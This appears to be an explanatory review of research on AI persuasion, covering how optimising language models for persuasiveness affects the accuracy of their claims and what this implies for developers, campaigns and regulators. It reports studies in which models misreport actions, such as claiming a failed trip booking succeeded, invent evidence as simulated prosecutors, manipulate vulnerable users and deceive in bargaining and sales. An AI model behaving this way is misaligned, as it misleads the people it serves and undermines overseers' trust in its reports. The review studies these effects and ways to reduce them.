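The experiments on permission to lie suggest that the false claims were probably a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that optimising models for persuasion may make them less truthful, but adds that the findings don't imply that inaccurate claims persuade better. It is still unclear why the more persuasive models were less accurate.

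### Selecting replies for persuasion

The clearest case is the reward model, because it selected replies for persuasiveness alone. Hackenburg and colleagues built it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that the model learned to predict from an unfinished exchange how far the person's opinion would move by the end. It also learned to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the last reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. In a live conversation, it worked like this:

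1. The person sends a message.
2. The persuading model writes 12 different replies (20 in the third experiment).
3. The reward model scores each reply for how persuasive it is likely to be.
4. The person sees only the reply with the highest score.

This procedure doesn't check whether a reply is true. Suppose one candidate reply correctly says that a new railway line would create 4,000 jobs, and another says 40,000. If earlier listeners were more impressed by large numbers, the reward model will score the second reply higher. This can happen without any instruction to deceive, and the false figure may simply be a mistake by the persuading model.

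With the open Llama models, using a reward model to choose replies raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. This loss is small, equivalent to one more inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations of ten claims each. But the reward model could only choose among replies to the same strategy prompt. If it could also have chosen between strategies, it would probably have favoured replies packed with information, and accuracy might have fallen further.

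Hackenburg and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained the Llama models on conversations from the more persuasive models in the first experiment, using only the quarter in which people's opinions had moved furthest beyond what their background and starting opinion predicted. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, while persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

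The gain in accuracy probably came from the choice of examples. By a rough count, three quarters of the conversations available as examples were with GPT-4o, whose claims were 85 percent accurate in the first experiment, compared with 69 and 74 percent for the two Llama models. A model that imitates a more accurate one may pick up some of its caution or its tendency to stick to well-known facts.

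Fine-tuning shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming noticeably less persuasive, which would be surprising if false claims had accounted for much of the persuasion. It doesn't show that persuasion and accuracy can rise together, because it didn't make the models more persuasive.

### Counting the true and false claims

To estimate what happens when a persuader uses every advantage at once, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict persuasion from the choice of language model, prompt, training method and personalisation. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in the average conversation, of which 16.0 percent were inaccurate.

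Multiplying these figures gives approximate numbers of true and false claims.

| Claims per conversation | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.60 | 22.50 | 4.0 times |
| True | 4.70 | 15.75 | 3.3 times |
| False | 0.90 | 6.75 | 7.5 times |

(The July 2025 preprint gave 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, which works out at about 15.5 true and 6.6 false.)

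True and false claims both increased, but false ones increased more than twice as fast in percentage terms. These conversations contained 11 more true claims and about six more false ones than an average conversation. The more persuasive models were therefore less accurate even though they used much more true evidence.

### Running out of facts

One explanation is that models run out of accurate facts. Suppose a model has learned ten solid facts about live facial recognition in Britain. It can use the best five if its instructions lead it to make five claims, but if they lead it to make 25, it has to fill the rest with imperfectly learned statistics and studies that may not exist.

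The third experiment allows a rough test, because the researchers assigned the information prompt at random and counted claims with and without it. The table multiplies the average number of claims by the average share that were accurate. The last column estimates how accurate the additional claims were, meaning those the model would not have made without the information prompt.

| Model | Accurate, other prompts (%) | Accurate, information prompt (%) | True claims | False claims | Accuracy of additional claims (%) |
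|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90 | 84 | 2.6 → 9.2 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 83 |
| GPT-4.5 | 82 | 72 | 6.8 → 16.1 | 1.5 → 6.2 | 66 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78 | 62 | 7.4 → 17.3 | 2.0 → 10.5 | 54 |
| Grok-3 | 73 | 45 | 9.5 → 15.8 | 3.5 → 19.4 | 28 |

Every model's additional claims were less accurate, and the more claims a model made, the less accurate the additional ones were. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5, the newer GPT-4o and Grok-3 all made 16 or 17 true claims per conversation, although their totals ranged from 22 to 35. That looks a little like a limit on how many true and relevant facts a model could supply in one conversation. Beyond that limit, Grok-3 seems to have added mostly errors. It was also less persuasive than the other two, so these errors evidently added little to its persuasiveness.

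Three models are too few to establish a ceiling, though, and the number of claims can't explain all of the difference in accuracy. The older GPT-4o made 10.9 claims with the information prompt, and 84 percent were accurate. The newer version made only 9.4 claims with the other prompts, but 78 percent were accurate. So about half of the accuracy gap between the two versions remained when they made similar numbers of claims, which suggests that the newer version's claims were less reliable as well as more numerous.

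The voter experiments also fit poorly with the idea that models run out of facts, which should make their accuracy fall as a conversation goes on. In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 5.6 points on a 100-point scale with each successive message. However, these conversations were short, and the system that wrote the messages could search the web, so it did not depend on what a model remembered.

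Lin and colleagues also found that telling a model to avoid facts didn't make it more accurate. In Canada, messages from the fact-free model scored 4.7 points lower on accuracy than those from the standard one, and in Poland there was no clear difference. A model that makes few specific claims can still give a misleading picture, and the checker may have given vague praise low scores.

Hackenburg and colleagues could test whether models became less accurate because they ran out of facts by using data they already have to compare the accuracy of claims in the first and last replies of the same conversations. If so, the last replies should be the least accurate, particularly with the information prompt.

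### Which side the model argues for

Accuracy also depends on the position a model has to defend. In the American election experiment, messages supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than messages supporting Kamala Harris. The researchers' regression implies that the gap narrowed from about 35 points in the first message to 9 in the last, mainly because the pro-Trump messages improved.

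Models arguing for the more right-leaning candidate were also less accurate in the other two countries, but the gap was much smaller. With the standard prompt, it was about 2 points in Canada, where the candidate was Pierre Poilievre, and about 6 points in Poland, where the candidate was Karol Nawrocki.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the American gap was specific to their system by having 12 other models write a first reply to each of 400 participants' opening statements. The models included GPT-4o, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama. The pro-Trump replies were again less accurate, by about 49 points on average. The models' overall scores ranged from 38 for Llama 3.3 to 62 for Qwen2.5. The original system's first replies had scored higher, at 66, perhaps because that system could look things up.

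These results don't show why the gap exists. Models' training text may contain more false claims in favour of some candidates than others, or a candidate's record may be harder to defend accurately on the issues participants raised. The gap was ten times larger for Trump than for Poilievre, so it probably has more to do with particular candidates than with the political right in general.

Taking sides doesn't always reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues also had models argue for and against a Massachusetts referendum on legalising psychedelic drugs. The median accuracy score was 90, and accuracy did not differ detectably between the two sides.

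The accuracy gap between candidates also differs from the tradeoff in the 2025 political experiments, because the less accurate side was not more persuasive. In Poland, the models with access to facts moved people 5.2 points towards each candidate, even though the messages for Nawrocki were less accurate.

### How far to trust the ratings

All of these results depend on automated fact-checkers, which applied different standards. Hackenburg and colleagues' checker rated individual claims. Lin and colleagues used a search model from Perplexity, which rated longer passages and sometimes marked them down for being one-sided. A passage about Harris's transparency scored 0 out of 100 for being "subjective and heavily biased". A passage about economic growth under Trump scored 25, partly because it left out growth that had begun under Barack Obama. The claim that Harris supported Medicare for All,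 a public health insurance plan she had backed earlier but no longer did, also scored 25.

Only the last of these is a plain factual error, and it looks like the result of out-of-date knowledge rather than an attempt to deceive. The 22.5-point gap therefore mixes falsehood with slant, so it doesn't measure how many more false claims the pro-Trump messages contained. This makes the two studies hard to compare.

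Lin and colleagues tested their fact-checking model for political bias in two ways. They had a Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had assessed. Its ratings correlated with the professionals' average at 0.79, higher than the 0.62 correlation among the professionals. They also showed 80 of the checker's verdicts on campaign messages to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. For every verdict, participants agreed on average. These results make gross bias unlikely, but the first test used news articles rather than chatbot messages, and participants in the second may simply have deferred to verdicts that came with reasons.

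A different problem with Hackenburg and colleagues' ratings is that they changed between experiments for the same models. The checker rated 80 percent of claims by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as accurate in the second experiment and 89 percent in the third, although both experiments used the same list of political issues. GPT-4.5's share rose from 70 to 81 percent. These differences are much too large to be due to chance, and a dated version of a model shouldn't change between experiments. Perhaps the checker became more lenient, or its web searches returned different pages.

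Comparisons between experiments are therefore not very reliable. This problem doesn't undermine the main results, because they compare conditions within one experiment, where a more lenient checker would raise both figures. Average scores show the same drop. The newer GPT-4o's average fell from 73 to 59 with the information prompt.

A subtler error could exaggerate the tradeoff even within one experiment. A model that has to produce 25 facts will include obscure ones, such as the results of a pilot scheme in a single town. The checker may give a true but obscure claim a low score if it can't find a source. The professional fact-checkers saw only messages from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so nobody has checked whether the ratings are equally good when Grok-3 makes dozens of claims. Underrating obscure claims could explain some of the drop in accuracy, but probably not a fall from 73 to 45 percent.

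### Whether the tradeoff is a law

Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasion does not necessarily come at the expense of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same conversational training to a set of open models, from very small to very large. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model was associated with 1.83 points more persuasion and claims that were about 5 percentage points more accurate. Larger models presumably contain more factual knowledge, so they can supply more evidence, and more of it is correct.

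The link between size and accuracy disappeared among models that companies had trained with their own methods. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's claims were accurate about 13 percentage points less often than those of GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier. A developer's choices in the final stages of training can evidently outweigh the advantage of size.

The 2026 comparison with expert humans also suggests that making many claims does not inevitably make a model inaccurate. When the researchers did not slow the models down, the models averaged about 37 claims per conversation, more than any model in the table above. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of these models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, who made far fewer claims, while others were much less accurate.

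That is good evidence that more persuasive models aren't always less accurate, but the tradeoff may still exist. Even the accurate models might have made fewer errors with a less demanding prompt, which the study didn't test. Newer models' accuracy also depends on what they argue for. For example, most of the claims that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 made in favour of conspiracy theories were false. But GPT-4o debunked such theories about as well when it had to be accurate as when it didn't.

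The tradeoff in the 2025 experiments therefore seems to result from asking models for as many facts as possible, or selecting their most persuasive replies, without also requiring the facts to be true. Researchers could test this by changing the reward-model procedure to discard every reply containing a claim that failed a fact-check before choosing the most persuasive of the 12. If each reply made four claims, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being accurate, about five of the 12 replies would remain. Choosing the best of five should lose some of the persuasive gain from choosing the best of 12, but probably not all of it.

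## What the results imply about incentives to manipulate

A persuader may lie because a particular falsehood would work better than anything true, or it may make false claims without checking them, because checking takes effort and doesn't make the claims more persuasive. Stafford thinks the false claims in the 2025 political experiments look like "bullshit" in the philosophical sense, meaning claims made without regard for whether they are true.

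On ordinary political issues, the evidence mainly suggests that campaigns have an incentive not to check a model's claims. Allowing a model to invent evidence did not make it measurably more persuasive about British policies, so a campaign would have little reason to order lies. But the most persuasive prompt also made the model less accurate, and people rarely noticed false claims. A campaign that measured only persuasion would therefore choose that prompt and have no reason to correct the errors.

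The evidence for an incentive to lie is stronger when the facts contradict the position being argued. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its persuasiveness much more when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it debunked them.

### An illustrative calculation

This calculation extends the earlier railway example by adding the risk of exposure. The numbers are again invented, except for the average of 0.3 points per claim. Suppose every claim, true or false, adds 0.3 points of persuasion, and a conversation has room for 30 claims. One advocate has 25 true claims to make and another has five.

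| | 25 true points | 5 true points |
|---|---|---|
| Effect using true claims only (points) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Effect after filling the conversation with inventions (points) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Gain from inventing (points) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Risk of exposure above which lying stops paying | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 |

If exposure wipes out the whole effect, as in the last row, a small risk of being caught is enough to deter the advocate with 25 true points, but the advocate with five still has an incentive to lie unless exposure is very likely.

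The same numbers show why an advocate who doesn't want to deceive anyone might still not check a model's claims. Suppose the model writes 30 claims and six are wrong. Deleting those six lowers the effect from 9.0 to 7.2 points. Even if the advocate can replace them with true claims, checking takes time and doesn't increase the effect.

Except in the last row, the calculation assumes constant returns, no detection and no loss of reputation. Returns probably diminish, as the 2026 comparison with expert humans suggests, but that would widen the relative difference between what the two advocates gain from inventing claims. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the advocate with five true points gains about ten times as much from inventing claims as the one with 25, rather than five times.

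The assumptions that lies go undetected and don't harm the advocate's reputation fit a single conversation better than a long campaign, in which journalists or opponents may expose the lies. The most doubtful assumption is that true and false claims are worth the same. The conspiracy experiments suggest that a well-chosen lie may be worth far more than 0.3 points, so even an advocate with 25 true claims could gain a lot by adding one lie.

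### Training a model on what works

These incentives can take effect without anyone deciding to deceive. If a developer trains a model on how an audience responds, training reinforces whatever produced the response.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to say that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed with an error the user could not see. In another, it acted as a therapist, and only 2 percent of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to encourage such behaviour in those users and to behave normally with everyone else.

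The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the trained model was weak by current standards and the researchers had designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour.

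In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for customers, votes and attention by having two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred and why. The researchers trained the models on the winning versions and, in the variant shown below, on the reasons too. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items, using GPT-4o to flag misrepresented products and disinformation.

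| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version (%) | Messages flagged, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 9 → 13 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 | 23 → 27 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 58 → 74 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 | 52 → 66 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 17 → 49 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 | 80 → 57 |

The counts, calculated from the published percentages, make the results look less dramatic than the abstract does. The abstract reports 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 17 to 49 posts. By a rough calculation, this is the only increase in the table that is clearly too large to be chance. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

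The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar traits instead of with biographies, disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, but populist rhetoric and misrepresentation of products still became more common.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to human ones, but misrepresentation can hardly explain it. Even if each of the four additional misleading pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.4 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained with the simulated audience. Misrepresentation was again mostly a by-product, unless GPT-4o missed many false claims.

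Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that optimisation had a much larger effect on honesty in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. They rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far the juror moved towards conviction.

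Some simulated jurors began with only a 10 percent belief that they should convict. The smaller of the two prosecutor models raised this to about 59 percent before training and about 96 percent after. With training, its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial with these jurors then included invented evidence, compared with 73 percent of trials with jurors who began at 50 percent. This fits the idea that inventing evidence helps most when the available evidence is not enough, although simulated jurors may be easier to fool than real ones.

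Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models were lying or failing to tell what was true. They showed the models claims that the prosecutors had invented and asked whether each was an accurate fact about the case. The models accepted some of the inventions as true, and did so more often as training went on, so some of the fabrication was error. But models trained to recognise invented claims almost perfectly still used about as many manipulative tactics as before when the reward did not depend on whether their claims were true.

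Subtracting points from the reward for each manipulative tactic worked better. The models used 55 to 57 percent fewer of these tactics per trial. They still became more persuasive, but only by 26 to 27 percent, much less than without the penalty. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the evidence.

Models that bargain with each other show a similar pattern. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training a model to maximise its own gains made it more deceptive, although deception was not part of the reward.

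### Rewards, permission and inconvenient facts

Models also respond to incentives without further training. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios. It varied whether the instructions banned or permitted manipulation, how large the reward was, and how much the model needed manipulation to succeed. The models interacted only with other models or scripts.

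Rewards and permission mattered most in tasks that the researchers describe as involving misstating future actions or acting manipulatively, such as bargaining, contributing to a shared fund or hiding emails from a user. In the bargaining task, a penalty large enough to make lying unprofitable nearly eliminated it in five of the six models. The sixth, Llama 3.3, lied about as often as it did without the penalty.

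Where models could misstate facts about the world, the difficulty of persuading honestly mattered most. In the sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product. The quality of the product affected the number of misleading answers more than three times as much as the instructions did, and almost nine times as much as the reward. Models misled the buyer mainly when an honest answer would have lost the sale, which resembles the results on conspiracy theories.

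This doesn't mean that commercial rewards are harmless, because the reward in the sales task was only a sentence in the prompt, such as a promise of 100 points per sale, and nothing happened to the model if it failed. Training on sales changes the model itself. An explicit ban on manipulation in the instructions worked well here, with every model giving misleading or false answers less than 5 percent of the time.

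The distinction between the two kinds of task is tentative. It rests on six tasks, and one test that accounted for this small number was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). However, Zaman and colleagues developed the distinction on five tasks and correctly predicted the pattern in the sixth before running it.

### Rivals and reputation

Stafford expects two things to limit dishonest persuasion. People who hear one side will usually hear the other too, especially during an election. And if models turn out to be unreliable, people will stop giving them the benefit of the doubt that their persuasiveness depends on.

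In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models compete for contracts in 50 scenarios, with GPT-4o as the client. False claims appeared in 80 to 92 percent of sessions, even when the rivals could question each other's statements and had no explicit permission to deceive. In single bids, permission to deceive led to more lying but little or no more success.

The models then revised their strategies after seeing how a session went. Among models allowed to deceive, Qwen's share of contracts won rose from 12 to 56 percent, and it also lied more. The revised strategies may have improved in other ways, so lying didn't necessarily cause the gain. But competition clearly didn't stop the models from lying. The simulated client could judge only what the bidders said, whereas a real client could ask for references.

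A rival also helps only if it can defend the truth. In one sample debate that Zaman and colleagues published, a Claude model argued for the true claim that Missouri repealed its school segregation laws about 22 years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. GPT-5.5 replied that the laws had been void since the ruling, which is correct but doesn't contradict the claim. The Claude model conceded anyway, and one simulated juror's belief in the claim fell from 85 to 5 percent. A single example can't show how often this happens.

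Some evidence suggests that sincerity helps. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. Yet in direct comparisons, judges tended to rate the models' arguments for the opposite positions higher in quality.

Competition can strengthen the incentive to lie. Using the numbers from the illustrative calculation, suppose two advocates with five true claims each argue for opposite sides. If both are honest, their effects cancel out. If one starts to lie, it gains a lead of 7.5 points, and the other can catch up only by lying too. Their effects then cancel out again, but voters have heard 50 invented claims.

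Whether reputation prevents manipulation depends on who is persuading. A company whose assistant people use every day has a lot to lose. A campaign that contacts each voter once, a week before the election, has much less to lose, and a covert operation has no public reputation to protect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

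Reputation also depends on people finding out that they were misled. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants found out because they were told the correct answers. Voters seldom get such clear feedback. They soon discover that a chatbot gave them the wrong polling date, but may never learn that it exaggerated the effect of a tax cut.

### What a fact check misses

Requiring accuracy costs an honest advocate little, but it doesn't remove the incentive to mislead with true statements.

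Checking only a model's individual claims may not reveal that it is persuading people of something false. In the July revision of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, 22.8 percent of the standard GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false when it could invent evidence. Requiring accuracy reduced this to 5.9 percent, close to the 4.0 percent for the model that debunked theories under the same rule. The model arguing for the theories still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, although a separate check rated about 91 percent of those theories false.

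A better test would measure what people believe after talking to the model. The developer of a shopping assistant, for example, could ask customers who had used the assistant about a product's known defects. If they knew less about the defects than people who had read a neutral description, the assistant would have misled them, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

### Consequences for developers, campaigns and regulators

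Developers who train models on sales, votes or engagement can't rely on an instruction to be truthful, because some of El and Zou's models became less accurate despite having one. The reward itself has to penalise false claims. This penalty may make a model less persuasive, so a company that adopts it alone could lose customers to competitors. Developers can also restrict what their customers train models to do. El and Zou report that OpenAI's service for customising models rejected their election data, but they found no comparable restrictions for sales or social media engagement.

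A campaign with the facts on its side has little to gain from lying and something to lose if journalists find out. It is more likely to be tempted to skip fact-checking. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Some of that saving could pay for fact-checking, especially since a campaign could check a set of claims once and restrict its chatbot to them. A campaign with the facts against it has a stronger motive to lie, so self-interest is less likely to keep it honest.

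An accuracy requirement is useful to regulators because it mostly burdens those who argue against the facts. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive commercial practices. El and Zou suggest that it could apply to one of their trained models, which wrote that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But the law covers commerce, so it doesn't obviously apply to political campaigns. The threshold of significant harm in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act may be hard to meet when a chatbot shifts each voter's opinion by a few points.

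Regulators could also require campaigns to keep records of their chatbots' conversations and instructions. An auditor could then look for facts that a chatbot consistently left out, which checking individual claims would not reveal.
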